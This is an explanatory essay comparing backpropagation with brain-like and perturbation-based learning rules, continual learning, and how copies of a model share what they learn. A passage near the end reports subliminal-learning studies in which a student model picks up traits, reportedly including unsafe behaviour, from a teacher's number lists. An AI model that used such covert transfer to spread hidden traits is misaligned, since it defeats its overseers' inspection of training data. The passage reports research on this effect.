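Engineers also alter gradients deliberately, most crudely by keeping only the sign of each one. In the two-weight network from earlier, the gradients were −2 and −0.5. A sign-only update with a step of 0.1 raises both weights by 0.1, to 0.6 and 2.1. The output rises from 1 to 1.26 and the loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.27, even though the update discarded the fourfold difference between the gradients.

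Moving every weight a small step against the sign of its gradient reduces the loss. The change in the loss is close to the sum of each gradient multiplied by the change in its weight, and every term in this sum is negative. The loss can still fall if some of the signs are wrong. In a network with many gradients of equal size, if a quarter of the signs were wrong, their effect would cancel that of another quarter that were right, and half of the improvement would remain.

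But taking signs can turn random errors into consistent ones. In the noise-scale example, the first weight had a gradient of 4 on half of the examples and −2 on the other half. The mean is 1, so the weight should fall. If an engineer used one example at a time and kept only the signs, the increases and decreases would cancel. It is therefore better to average the gradients before taking the sign.

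Adam, which is used in much of modern training, is a less extreme version of the same idea. For each weight, it keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient, then divides the first by the square root of the second. The result is about 1 whether the gradient is steady at 0.001 or at 10. If the gradient alternates between 1 and −1, the first average is close to zero and the weight barely moves. Adam's first step is almost the same as a sign-only update. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super with a version of Adam that averages the gradient over roughly the last ten steps, so most of the gradients used in each update had been computed at slightly earlier values of the weights.

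*Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (2026) compares training methods on small language models, including a newer one called Muon. Muon treats all the weights between two layers as one table, or matrix. The gradient for this matrix combines several independent patterns of change, and a few are often much stronger than the rest. Muon gives them all about the same strength. For example, if the gradient matrix has 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, Muon replaces both numbers with about 1. The weaker pattern then changes the weights as much as the stronger one, which can help if it carries information that would otherwise have little effect.

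These methods all use backpropagation to find which way to move each weight, but largely determine how far to move it by other means. None of them therefore follows the exact gradient, even of a single batch.

### Guessing with random changes

If the size of a gradient matters so little, a learner might be able to replace backpropagation with the random trial and error that Hinton rejected for large networks.

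In the two-weight network, suppose the learner raises both weights by the same tiny amount. The loss falls at a rate of 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, so the learner estimates a gradient of −2.5 for each weight. Next it raises the first weight and lowers the second. The loss now falls at a rate of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, which gives estimates of −1.5 for the first weight and +1.5 for the second. The averages, −2 and −0.5, are the exact gradients. But the second trial alone would have moved the second weight the wrong way, because the first weight had a much larger effect on the loss.

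The same calculation works for n weights with true gradients g₁ to gₙ. Each weight moves up or down at random, and v₁ to vₙ are 1 for up and −1 for down. The loss changes at a rate of g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + … + gₙvₙ. To estimate the gradient for the first weight, the learner multiplies this rate by v₁. Since v₁ × v₁ = 1, the result is g₁ plus a random term for each of the other weights. These terms average to zero, but their sum has variance g₂² + g₃² + … + gₙ².

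Each weight's estimate contains such noise from all the others. Summed over all n weights, the variance is n − 1 times the squared length of the gradient. The noise scale of random perturbation is therefore n − 1, counted in trials instead of examples. By the formula of McCandlish and colleagues, one trial achieves only 1/n of the improvement that the exact gradient would give. A network with a billion weights would need about a billion trials per step to achieve half of that improvement, which is hardly better than changing the weights one at a time. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient with only a few times the computation of a forward pass.

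Stochastic rounding and random perturbation both give gradient estimates that are right on average, but that isn't enough to make an estimate good. The error in each weight's gradient depends on a few nearby numbers with rounding, but on every other weight in the network with perturbation.

The learner can reduce the noise by perturbing the activities of the units instead of the weights. Two layers of 1,000 units can have a million weights between them, so there are far fewer activities to vary than weights. Hinton also mentioned dividing the network into small groups and giving each its own objective. With 1,000 weights in a group, the noise scale is 999 no matter how many groups there are. But it is difficult to find local objectives that serve the network as a whole.

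Ikemoto (2026), in *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks*, used random variation differently. His units fire at random as part of their normal operation. If one unit's activity happens to rise by 0.1 and the input to a unit in the next layer rises by 0.2 on average, the weight between them must be about 2. The network can estimate all its weights this way and send the error back through the estimates, without reading the actual weights. The noise in each estimate comes mainly from other units in the same layer, not from the whole network. On part of a standard set of handwritten digits, networks with up to four hidden layers came within two percentage points of backpropagation. The test was small, but it shows that a learner can get useful gradients from an estimate of its own forward pass.

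### Evolution strategies for language models

Two papers from 2025 appear to contradict the argument about random perturbation. Both use evolution strategies, in which a program makes many copies of a network, changes each copy's weights at random, scores the copies and moves the original's weights towards the changes that scored well. Each copy is one trial of the same trial-and-error method.

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used it to fine-tune language models (train them further for a particular task) with up to 8 billion weights. The main task was to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on given numbers. With only 30 copies per step, the method got better results than standard reinforcement learning methods that use backpropagation. By the formula above, 30 trials with 8 billion weights should achieve less than a hundred-millionth of the possible improvement.

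The formula assumes that the loss curves equally in every direction. If most changes to the weights have almost no effect on the task, the noise in those directions does no harm. Suppose only 100 independent directions matter, and the loss curves equally in each. The noise scale is then 99, however many weights the model has. With 30 trials, the model achieves 30/129, or about 23 percent, of the improvement.

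Fine-tuning may well have few directions that matter, because the model already has most of the abilities it needs. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta adjusted just 200 numbers, spread across all of a model's weights by a fixed random rule, and got 90 percent of the performance of full fine-tuning on a test of recognizing paraphrases. Pretraining, the original training on large amounts of text, is different because 200 numbers can't hold billions of unrelated facts, and Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored about 2 bits of such facts in every weight.

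The comparison with reinforcement learning is also weaker evidence against backpropagation than it seems. In the standard methods, a model writes several answers and each answer gets a single score. Backpropagation can compute how to make any word in an answer more likely, but not which words improved the score, so these methods also have to estimate that by random trial. Qiu and colleagues therefore compared two methods that rely on random trial, and neither had an exact gradient of the score.

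The second paper, *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025), is closer to a real challenge. It introduced a method called EGGROLL, which builds the random change to each weight matrix from two much thinner matrices, so running many copies of the model takes much less computation. EGGROLL was competitive with a standard reinforcement learning method at improving a language model's reasoning. The researchers also pretrained a small language model from scratch without backpropagation, using only whole-number arithmetic and up to 262,144 copies.

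So pretraining without backpropagation is possible. But each step needs a forward pass for every copy, and a population that large was necessary for a model far smaller than the ones companies sell. Some of this computation is useful, since the copies can process different text, just as an ordinary batch contains different examples. But the result is still far from showing that evolution strategies could pretrain a model with a trillion weights at a reasonable cost.

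### How much exactness Hinton's premise needs

Most of the arithmetic does not need high precision. Large-scale pretraining has so far depended on a signal for each weight that takes little compute to obtain and points roughly the right way. Backpropagation provides one even with 4-bit numbers, while a single score for the whole network does not. Hinton was therefore right that trial and error scales badly, at least when there is a lot to learn, but backpropagation does not need "perfect knowledge" of the forward pass.

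The ninefold error in the earlier example of ten faulty layers is also less serious than it seems, because the gradient still has the right sign and Adam would remove most of the excess. Errors are more dangerous when a unit affects the output along several paths. If one path contributes 1 to the gradient and another contributes −0.9, the total is 0.1. A 20 percent error in the second path changes its contribution to −1.08 and the total to −0.08. The weight then moves the wrong way, and will do so every time if the error comes from a fixed hardware fault.

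A digital computer avoids such faults easily, which is a real advantage, but less exact hardware might also work if it could measure its own errors or keep them random. Low precision alone wouldn't rule out the brain either. Bartol and colleagues could distinguish about 26 sizes of synapse, while a number in NVIDIA's format has only 15 possible values before scaling. A synapse has no 32-bit copy for accumulating tiny changes, but it could get the same result on average if it had a small chance of changing by a whole step each time, as in stochastic rounding. Each synapse would still need its own signal about which way to change.

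## Brain-like learning rules tested against backpropagation

Theorists have proposed several learning rules that would give each synapse its own signal about which way to change, and engineers can program these rules into ordinary neural networks to compare them with backpropagation.

### Random feedback

In the two-weight network, backpropagation multiplies the output error by w2 to calculate the change to w1. Feedback alignment, which Lillicrap and colleagues introduced in 2016, multiplies it by a fixed random number instead, so the return path doesn't depend on w2. Because w2 is 2, a random number of 1 gives w1 half the correction that backpropagation would give, but still moves it in the right direction.

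If the random number is −1, w1 moves the wrong way at first, but the network still learns. With small steps, w1 falls from 0.5 to below zero and the output drops to about −1.7. Once the middle unit is negative, the ordinary update for w2 lowers w2 until it is negative too. The output then climbs to the target of 2, with w1 at about −2.4 and w2 at about −0.8. Because w2 now has the same sign as the random feedback, the feedback moves w1 in the right direction. In larger networks, as Scardecchia describes, the forward weights come to match the feedback only partially.

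Direct feedback alignment is a variant that sends the output error straight to every layer through separate random connections. In *What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss*, Hao, Wan and Zhai (2026) tested both feedback alignment and the direct variant on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their networks consisted of blocks that each add to the signal passing through. With two blocks, backpropagation classified 60.7 percent of the test pictures correctly, feedback alignment 34.5 percent and the direct variant 29.7 percent.

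The random-feedback networks did better than the 10 percent expected from guessing, but training their blocks with random feedback achieved nothing or made things worse. When Hao and colleagues froze the blocks at their random starting weights and trained only the parts before and after them, the network got 34.9 percent. In a version with four blocks, feedback alignment sent the last block a signal that nearly matched the true gradient, while the signal to the first block was almost unrelated to it. All the methods used the same training settings, so random feedback might do somewhat better with settings chosen for it.

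Feedback works much better when the return path contains some information about the forward weights. Sign-symmetry uses only their signs, so it would multiply the error by 1 whether w2 was 2 or 0.2. Kolen–Pollack learning applies the same changes to each forward weight and its feedback partner, and both slowly decay. If one starts at 2 and the other at −1, and each loses 1 percent per step, the difference falls from 3 to about 0.15 after 300 steps. Weight Mirror sends noise through the network and estimates the forward weights from the resulting activity, much like Ikemoto's noise-driven networks. A brain could conceivably do either of the last two, although there is no direct evidence that it does.

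### Letting the network settle

In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the network computes the mismatch between the predicted and actual activity. When the network only has an input, the activities match the predictions and the result is an ordinary forward pass. During training, the output is fixed at the target, and the other units adjust their activity to minimize the energy, which is half the sum of the squared mismatches. Each weight then changes in proportion to the activity of the sending unit times the mismatch at the receiving unit.

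In the two-weight network, with the output fixed at 2, keeping the middle unit at 0.5 leaves a mismatch of 1 at the output. Raising it to 1 removes that mismatch but creates one of 0.5 at the middle unit. The energy is lowest at an activity of 0.9, where the mismatches are 0.4 at the middle unit and 0.2 at the output. The weight changes are then proportional to 0.4 for w1 and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for w2. Backpropagation would have changed them in proportion to 2 and 0.5. Both rules raise both weights, but in different proportions.

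Equilibrium propagation is a more general method for systems that settle into a low-energy state, including some physical devices. It nudges the output slightly towards the target, lets the system settle and estimates the gradient from the change in its state. In the example network, adding a small multiple of the loss to the energy provides the nudge. With a multiple of 0.01, the estimated gradient for w1 is −1.905, while the true one is −2. Nudging the output away from the target by the same amount gives −2.105. The centred version of the method uses both nudges and gives −2.005.

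Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) combined the two methods this way in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*. They trained a ten-layer network to sort full-size ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The correct class was missing from the network's five best guesses for 13.23 percent of the pictures, compared with 12.2 percent for backpropagation. They believe that neither method had worked at this scale before. Whether this is true depends on what counts as predictive coding, because *Predictive Coding-based Deep Neural Network Fine-tuning for Computationally Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2025) mentions earlier recurrent versions with less competitive results on ImageNet.

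A predictive coding network works exactly like an ordinary one after training, so both rules trained the same kind of network, which makes the comparison unusually fair. Predictive coding takes a lot of computation on ordinary chips because each example needs a forward pass and then two rounds of settling, each taking several iterations. Al Mubasher and Awad report that an earlier version of predictive coding, designed to reproduce backpropagation's gradients, needed about 100 times as much computation as backpropagation. Researchers have since made some simulations more than 100 times faster by having the network adjust the mismatches instead of the activities.

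The main appeal of equilibrium propagation is that a physical device could do the settling itself. But Kerjan and colleagues, who work for Rain AI, ran these experiments on conventional graphics chips, and they say it is unclear whether such a device could run this version efficiently.

### Forward-forward since 2022

Hinton's forward-forward rule gives every layer its own objective, so earlier layers can't be adjusted to produce the features later layers need. Hinton wrote that this "seems like a major weakness compared with backpropagation", and suggested adding connections from later layers back to earlier ones. On handwritten digits, his network reached an error of 1.36 percent after 60 passes through the data, while backpropagation takes about 20 passes to do as well. The most accurate way to use a trained network is slow because it tests every possible label, which would take 1,000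 runs per picture for ImageNet.

Newer versions avoid this by having each layer predict the class directly. In *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding* (Gong, Staszewski and Xu, 2025), each layer divides its output into patches and measures the average squared activity in each. Fixed random weights turn these measurements into a prediction, and the layer changes its own weights to improve the prediction. Gong and colleagues report 51.58 percent accuracy on ImageNet, but Al Mubasher and Awad list only 26.21 percent for the same paper, perhaps from an earlier version. *Hyperspherical Forward-Forward with Prototypical Representations* (2026) gives each layer a set of learned reference patterns for every class. This method reached 25.70 percent.

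Depth has been a persistent difficulty. Gong and colleagues found that in an eight-layer network trained with the older rule, the later layers became worse at the task. Jiang, Al-Hashimi and Xu (2026), in *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning*, got the rule to work with 16 layers by also measuring how the activities of different units vary together. Their network scored 73.01 percent on a 100-class version of ImageNet.

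They then divided the network into blocks and let gradients flow between layers within each block but not between blocks. The score rose to 83.98 percent, 3.6 points below backpropagation. The fully local version had been almost 15 points behind, so restoring part of the backward pass closed about three-quarters of the gap.

### How the rules compare on ImageNet

*Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (Bartunov, Hinton and colleagues, 2018) convinced many researchers that brain-like rules don't scale. In its experiments, several of these rules did well on handwritten digits but failed on ImageNet. Feedback alignment got about 6.9 percent of the ImageNet pictures right. Target propagation, which gives each layer a target activity instead of an error signal, hardly learned at all.

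The *Hyperspherical Forward-Forward* paper compares that 6.9 percent with 71.59 percent for backpropagation, but the two figures come from very different networks. Bartunov and colleagues used networks without shared weights, since a brain has no obvious way to copy a synapse's strength to thousands of positions. According to Al Mubasher and Awad, feedback alignment got about a quarter of backpropagation's accuracy in that study, so backpropagation reached only about 28 percent. Feedback alignment still did much worse, but the comparison with a modern network exaggerates the gap.

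The table shows the progress since then. Accuracy is for the network's first guess unless the table specifies five guesses.

| Rule | Network | Accuracy | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback alignment (2018) | No shared weights | 6.9% | about 28% |
| Weight Mirror (2019) | 50 layers | 76.6% | 77.1% |
| Product feedback alignment (2024) | 18 layers | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Forward-forward, Gong and colleagues (2025) | Convolutional | 51.6% | 76.2%, with a different network |
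| Forward-forward with reference patterns (2026) | 16 layers | 25.7% | 71.6% |
| Predictive coding with equilibrium propagation (2026) | 10 layers | 86.8%, five guesses | 87.8%, five guesses |

The most accurate brain-like rules are also the ones that best approximate backpropagation's gradient. They avoid copying the forward weights exactly, but they still send information about the output error back through the network. Rules that don't do this are much less accurate. The table therefore gives some support to the idea that the cortex approximates gradients, but no rule in it beats backpropagation.

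In 2023, Hinton claimed that backpropagation scales much better than any known procedure for analog hardware. That claim is now less certain because equilibrium propagation, which was designed with such hardware in mind, has come within about a point of backpropagation on ImageNet, though only in simulation.

Results on smaller tasks are harder to judge. Al Mubasher and Awad describe dendritic localized learning, a rule modelled on the separate compartments of a neuron, as competitive with backpropagation on small photographs. But the Fudan University group that developed the rule later wrote in *Biologically Plausible Learning via Bidirectional Spike-Based Distillation* (2025) that it "generally performs poorly across benchmarks". The paper proposes a successor that uses only spikes and reports results comparable to backpropagation on pictures, text characters and time series. One network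 turns an input into a concept, another turns the concept back into an input, and each layer learns to match its counterpart in the other network. However, the loss compares the activity of a whole layer across all the examples in a batch, which requires more information than is available at a single synapse.

None of these rules has trained a language model of the kind behind chatbots. The survey's best candidate for learning over time is e-prop, in which each synapse keeps a fading record of its recent activity and combines it with an error signal when one arrives, so the network doesn't need to replay a sequence backwards. E-prop has learned to recognize speech sounds and play two Atari games, and its performance came closer to that of standard training but did not match it.

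### Prospective configuration

Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) made the strongest claim for a brain-like rule in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, published in Nature Neuroscience. They argued that predictive coding can learn better than backpropagation because the neurons first settle into the activity they should have after learning, before the weights change to make that activity permanent. They call this prospective configuration.

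Their example is a bear that fishes in a river. When it sees the river, it expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day the bear has an injured ear and hears nothing, but it still smells the fish. It should stop expecting the sound but still expect the smell.

Suppose one input for the sight of the river drives one middle unit, which drives one output for the sound and one for the smell. All three weights are 1, so the network predicts 1 for both. The targets are now 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell. Only the sound prediction is wrong, so backpropagation lowers the two weights that lead to it, from the river to the middle unit and from the middle unit to the sound. But the smell prediction also depends on the first weight, so the bear now expects less of the smell.

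With prospective configuration, the middle unit settles at 2/3, a compromise between the three mismatches. At that activity level the network would predict too little smell, so the rule strengthens the connection to the smell and weakens the other two. The table compares the rules after one update, with step sizes chosen so that both reduce the expected sound by about the same amount.

| | Before | Backpropagation | Prospective configuration |
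|---|---|---|---|
| Expected sound | 1 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Expected smell | 1 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

*Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding* (2026) explains the effect mathematically for networks without nonlinear units. If r is the list of output errors (each target minus the output), the energy after settling is

E = ½ rᵀS⁻¹r

Here the matrix S describes how strongly changes in earlier layers affect each output and which outputs they affect together. The network learns from S⁻¹r instead of r. In the bear example, S has 2s on the diagonal and 1s elsewhere, so the errors of −1 for the sound and 0 for the smell become −2/3 and 1/3. The 1/3 is the correction that protects the smell output. The same paper shows that the mechanism still works when connections skip layers.

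Song and colleagues tested the idea in small networks, mostly on pictures of clothing. These networks learned better than ones trained with backpropagation when they saw one example at a time, had few examples or alternated between two tasks. The model also reproduced some puzzling results from animal experiments. In one, rats that had learned to fear a light and a noise together became more afraid of the light after hearing the noise without a shock. Standard backpropagation would not change the response to a light that isn't there.

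The results are promising because people seem to have an advantage over machines in these conditions. But the protection in the bear example depends on the bear being able to smell the salmon. If the bear had a cold that day, the network would have no target for the smell and couldn't correct it. By the time the expected sound had fallen to 0.64, the expected smell would have fallen to about 0.74, which is worse than with backpropagation. Backpropagation could also repair most of its own damage on later visits, when the smell would be stronger than expected. The advantage is therefore greatest when a learner gets only a few examples and each one includes what it should keep predicting.

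The ImageNet result doesn't show that prospective configuration works at scale. Kerjan and colleagues used nudges because weak ones make the rule approximate backpropagation, whereas Song and colleagues relied on the differences from backpropagation that appear when the target strongly influences the network. Kerjan and colleagues also tried moving the output directly towards the target, which is closer to standard predictive coding. This did about as well as nudging on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, but clearly worse on a reduced-size version of ImageNet, so predictive coding has so far scaled best when it behaves most like backpropagation.

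### Catastrophic forgetting

Prospective configuration reduces interference within one update, but a lifelong learner also has to retain what it learned years ago. Suppose a network predicts taxi fares from kilometres travelled and minutes waited, with one weight for each. Both weights start at zero, and the network first trains on a 1 km ride with one minute of waiting, which costs 4 euros. Gradient descent raises both weights to 2. The network then trains only on a 1 km ride without waiting, which costs 3 euros. This raises the distance weight to 3 and leaves the waiting weight at 2, so the network now predicts 5 euros for the first ride instead of 4.

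The correct tariff, 3 euros per kilometre and 1 euro per minute, fits both rides. Gradient descent finds it if training alternates between them. So the network had enough weights and data, but it forgot because of the order of the data. This is why companies shuffle their training text.

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain does something similar. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, they described a network that had learned facts about plants and animals and then had to learn about penguins, which are birds but swim instead of flying. Trained only on penguins, it learned about them quickly but lost some of what it had learned about other animals. It learned more slowly when they mixed the penguin facts with the old material, but it kept what it had learned before.

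According to their theory, the hippocampus stores a new experience immediately, using patterns of activity that overlap little with those for other memories. It later replays the experience to the cortex, partly during sleep. Each replay changes the cortex a little, and the cortex keeps processing other experiences in between. This explains why people with damage to the hippocampus often lose recent memories but keep old ones, which the cortex has already absorbed.

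McClelland and colleagues modelled the cortex with a network trained by backpropagation. They assumed that the cortex, like the network, would suffer from catastrophic forgetting if it learned quickly from one thing at a time. On this view, people can learn throughout life because the brain has two memory systems and transfers knowledge between them, so the cortex's learning rule could be ordinary.

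The hippocampus, however, seems to have an unusual learning rule, since a single prolonged electrical event in a neuron's dendrites can change its synapses. If such an event happens while a mouse runs along a track, the neuron may fire at that place on the next lap. Yujie Wu and Wolfgang Maass (2025) modeled this process in *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity (BTSP) provides content addressable memory with binary synapses and one-shot learning*. Their network, whose synapses had only two strengths, stored patterns after a single presentation and could recall them from incomplete versions.

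In this model, the electrical events occur in a small random selection of neurons, so each new memory leaves most synapses unchanged. If one neuron in 200 has an event for each memory, about 61 percent of the neurons will have had none after 100 more memories. The rule doesn't need an error signal to travel back through the network. It is therefore very good at storing individual events quickly, but it doesn't find features that help with many tasks. Backpropagation in a deep network does find such features, and a system could use both methods.

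### Language models that keep learning

Engineers have tried several ways of updating a language model's weights without damaging what it knows. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues taught a model new facts and then tested it on questions it could answer before. Its score on the old questions fell by 89 percent when they updated all the weights and by 71 percent when they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

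Their own method reduced the loss to 11 percent with the same amount of new learning. It uses a model with a very large table of memory slots, only a few of which are active for any token. The researchers update only the slots that are used much more for the new facts than for ordinary text. This resembles how the hippocampus is thought to keep memories apart, but the weights still change by backpropagation.

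Training data also affects forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning damaged earlier abilities less than training on example answers, even when both methods taught the new task equally well. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it already had some chance of giving, so it tends to find a solution close to its existing behaviour. Forgetting depended largely on how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from those it gave before.

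In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld and colleagues combined this idea with in-context learning. One copy of the model gets a demonstration in its input and acts as the teacher. Another copy answers without the demonstration and learns to match the teacher. The model forgot much less than with ordinary training on the demonstrations and could learn several skills in succession. The method loosely resembles the theory of McClelland and colleagues, with the context as a fast, temporary memory and the weights as a slow, permanent one.

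As well as forgetting old tasks, a network can lose its ability to learn new ones. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of ImageNet picture apart. With standard backpropagation, accuracy fell from 89 percent on early tasks to 77 percent by the 2,000th. The extended form of backpropagation that Sutton favours prevented this decline by occasionally resetting a few little-used units.

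These results weaken the claim that lifelong learning requires a different way of assigning credit, but they don't show that machines can already do it as well as people. A few skills or a batch of facts is very little compared with years of varied experience, and the models usually need repeated training on each new item. People also forget a great deal, but learning some new facts rarely makes them lose most of their general knowledge.

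### Worse rules or unsuitable tests

Brain-like rules may score lower than backpropagation because they are worse, or because researchers test them in conditions that suit backpropagation. Al Mubasher and Awad give some weight to the second explanation. They cite the "hardware lottery", the idea that a method succeeds partly because it suits the available machines, as backpropagation suits today's chips.

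Unsuitable hardware slows a learning rule down but doesn't directly make it less accurate. A digital chip can simulate feedback alignment exactly, and Hao and colleagues' network still did no better than one with frozen blocks. Hardware can affect accuracy indirectly, because researchers can't practically train large networks or try many settings when a rule takes 100 times as much computation.

Those settings can make an enormous difference. *Hyperspherical Forward-Forward* reports that equilibrium propagation reached 10.32 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network, about the same as guessing. Laborieux and colleagues had reported 88.3 percent on the same pictures in 2021, after correcting a bias in the rule's gradient estimates. A poor score for a brain-like rule may therefore mean only that nobody has yet found out how to use it. Researchers have had decades to learn how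 to use backpropagation, and engineers have chosen network designs partly because they train well with it.

The experiments with forward-forward are better evidence that some rules are worse than backpropagation. Jiang and colleagues redesigned the objective for this rule, and their network still gained 11 points when they let gradients pass between neighbouring layers. Each layer seems to need information about what later layers do with its output, and different hardware seems unlikely to remove that need.

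The choice of task could matter more. The usual tests present shuffled examples in batches, many times over, and animals never learn this way. Song and colleagues' rule beat backpropagation in tests they designed to be closer to natural learning. Researchers could test whether this advantage holds in larger networks by training one as large as Kerjan and colleagues' on one example at a time, with a strong influence from the target. They could then compare it with backpropagation that uses well-chosen settings and replays old examples.

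## Pooling what many copies of a model have learned

Even if a brain-like rule matched backpropagation in a single network, digital systems would keep an advantage that Hinton has sometimes rated above the learning rule itself. In *Can the brain do weight-sharing?*, the abstract of a workshop talk, he concluded that the main thing that makes digital intelligence superior is "the ability to have many copies of exactly the same model" on different hardware. Together, the copies can process far more data than any one of them could. How much this strengthens the case for digital learning depends on whether the copies learn more from the data or only process it faster.

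### Averaging the gradients

Suppose two copies of a network each have a single weight w, which starts at 0. The loss is ½(w − 1)² on the first copy's data and ½(w − 3)² on the second's. The gradients are w − 1 and w − 3, which at w = 0 equal −1 and −3, and their average is −2.

The mean of the two losses is ½(w − 2)² + ½, and its gradient at w = 0 is also −2. The gradient of the mean loss always equals the mean of the gradients, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. Copies with the same weights that average their gradients therefore take the same step, apart from rounding, as one machine that processed all their data as a single batch.

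Training ends at w = 2, where each copy has a loss of ½, though either could have reached zero by training alone. OhmyNews raised this problem in its March 2026 criticism of Hinton: a lower weight may suit one server's data while a higher one suits another's. Averaging produces a compromise, as it does between two examples in an ordinary batch. A copy in a small minority benefits very little from it. If 999 copies had the first loss and one had the second, training would end at w = 1.002.

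The conflict disappears if the network has a spare weight and an input that shows which case applies. Suppose it has a second weight v and a second input s, which is −1 in the first copy's data and 1 in the second's, and its output is w + v·s. The targets are still 1 and 3. If both weights start at zero, the average gradients are −2 for w and −1 for v. One step with a step size of 1 gives w = 2 and v = 1, so the output is 1 for the first copy's data and 3 for the second's. A question put to a chatbot often shows which case applies, for instance by naming the country whose law the user is asking about.

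### How many bits the copies exchange

A gradient for a network with a trillion weights, at 16 bits each, is 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) found that human languages all convey about 39 bits a second. At that rate, speaking one gradient would take about 13,000 years.

This comparison exaggerates how much more the machines learn from each other. The 39 bits measure how hard it is to predict the next syllable, not how much the listener learns. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* explains that a language with 5 bits per syllable in effect leaves the listener guessing among 32 possibilities for each syllable. Saying "three euros per kilometre" takes about two seconds, or fewer than 100 bits, and the listener can then price any ride with that taxi company.

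The machines' figure is inflated too. Allen-Zhu and Li measured a capacity of 2 bits per weight, so a network with a trillion weights can store 2 trillion bits in total. A single gradient has eight times as many bits, and training takes many thousands of steps, so most of what the copies send each other can't be stored as knowledge.

Engineers have found that they can leave out nearly all of the data that machines exchange when training a model together. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) compares ways of training a language model on two machines, using perplexity, a form of the loss that is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Standard gradient averaging reached a perplexity of 34.13 with the machines exchanging 200,000 gigabytes. A method that exchanged 6.7 gigabytes, about 30,000 times less, reached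 35.48.

Even sending the text itself would take fewer bits. A batch of 25 million tokens, at about 17 bits per token, contains around 425 million bits, nearly 40,000 times fewer than the gradient. But every copy would then have to process all of the text, and sharing gradients avoids that repetition. People can hand over a book in a second, but each recipient has to repeat the work of reading it.

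### Learning from another network's outputs

Two networks with different designs can't average their weight changes, but one can still learn from the other by distillation. Because the student copies the teacher's probabilities for wrong answers as well as right ones, it gets more out of each example than it would from the text alone. It still has to process every example, and what it learns usually depends on which examples it gets. A human pupil gets less information, because a teacher says one sentence at a time and can't list the probability of every sentence they might have said.

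In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that distillation can also pass on traits that the examples don't seem to contain, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe and repeat the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, then train a student model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes answers "cats". According to *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), the same procedure can pass on unsafe behaviour.

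A toy network shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose a model's liking for cats equals its first weight, its answer to number questions equals the sum of its two weights, and both weights start at 1. The teacher's first weight rises to 2, so its answer rises from 2 to 3. A student that also starts with both weights at 1 is trained only on number questions and learns to answer 3. Gradient descent raises both of its weights to 1.5, so its liking for cats rises half as much as the teacher's. A student that started with weights of 2 and 3 would have to lower its answer from 5 to 3. Its weights would fall to 1 and 2, so its liking for cats would fall too.

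Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, found that a small image network could learn to recognize handwritten digits by training only on a teacher network's responses to random noise, provided that both networks had started from the same weights. The closer the student's internal activity came to the teacher's, the better it recognized digits. When several teachers taught one student, their influences cancelled out, even though each teacher's outputs contained a similar amount of information about the digits.

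In language models the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all the student's weights instead of using LoRA to train only a small added set. It also depended on the prompt. After training on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, one student mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers when given the same opening instructions as in training. Without them, the figure fell to 12.9 percent, not far above the untrained model's 8.9 percent. Chauhan and Shah saw the effect when they trained the students' own weights, so LoRA can't explain every case. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* found much weaker transfer between different models than between copies of the same one.

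A shared starting point therefore lets digital models influence each other in a way people can't. But this influence transfers a few traits unreliably, while averaging gradients gives every copy the same new weights.

### How many copies can help

Adding copies makes each batch larger, which brings the averaged gradient closer to the exact one, but this helps only up to a point, called the critical batch size. Up to that size, a larger batch saves time and reaches about the same loss for a given amount of text. Beyond it, the loss for the same amount of text gets worse.

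Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured this limit on two language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They took saved versions of each model from different points in its training and continued from each with several batch sizes for 2 billion tokens. They then looked for the largest batch that raised the loss by no more than 0.01. The limit was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens. (The gradient noise scale, the older way of estimating the limit, gave figures several orders of magnitude too low.)

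If each copy processed one document per step, about 4,000 copies could usefully pool their gradients late in training, and the next 4,000 would add little. Hinton's "thousands" of copies is therefore about right for models of this size, but at the start of training even a few dozen could be too many. Merrill and colleagues therefore started with a small batch and doubled it twice as the limit rose. Their 1-billion-weight model reached a slightly lower loss than the original with 43 percent fewer steps.

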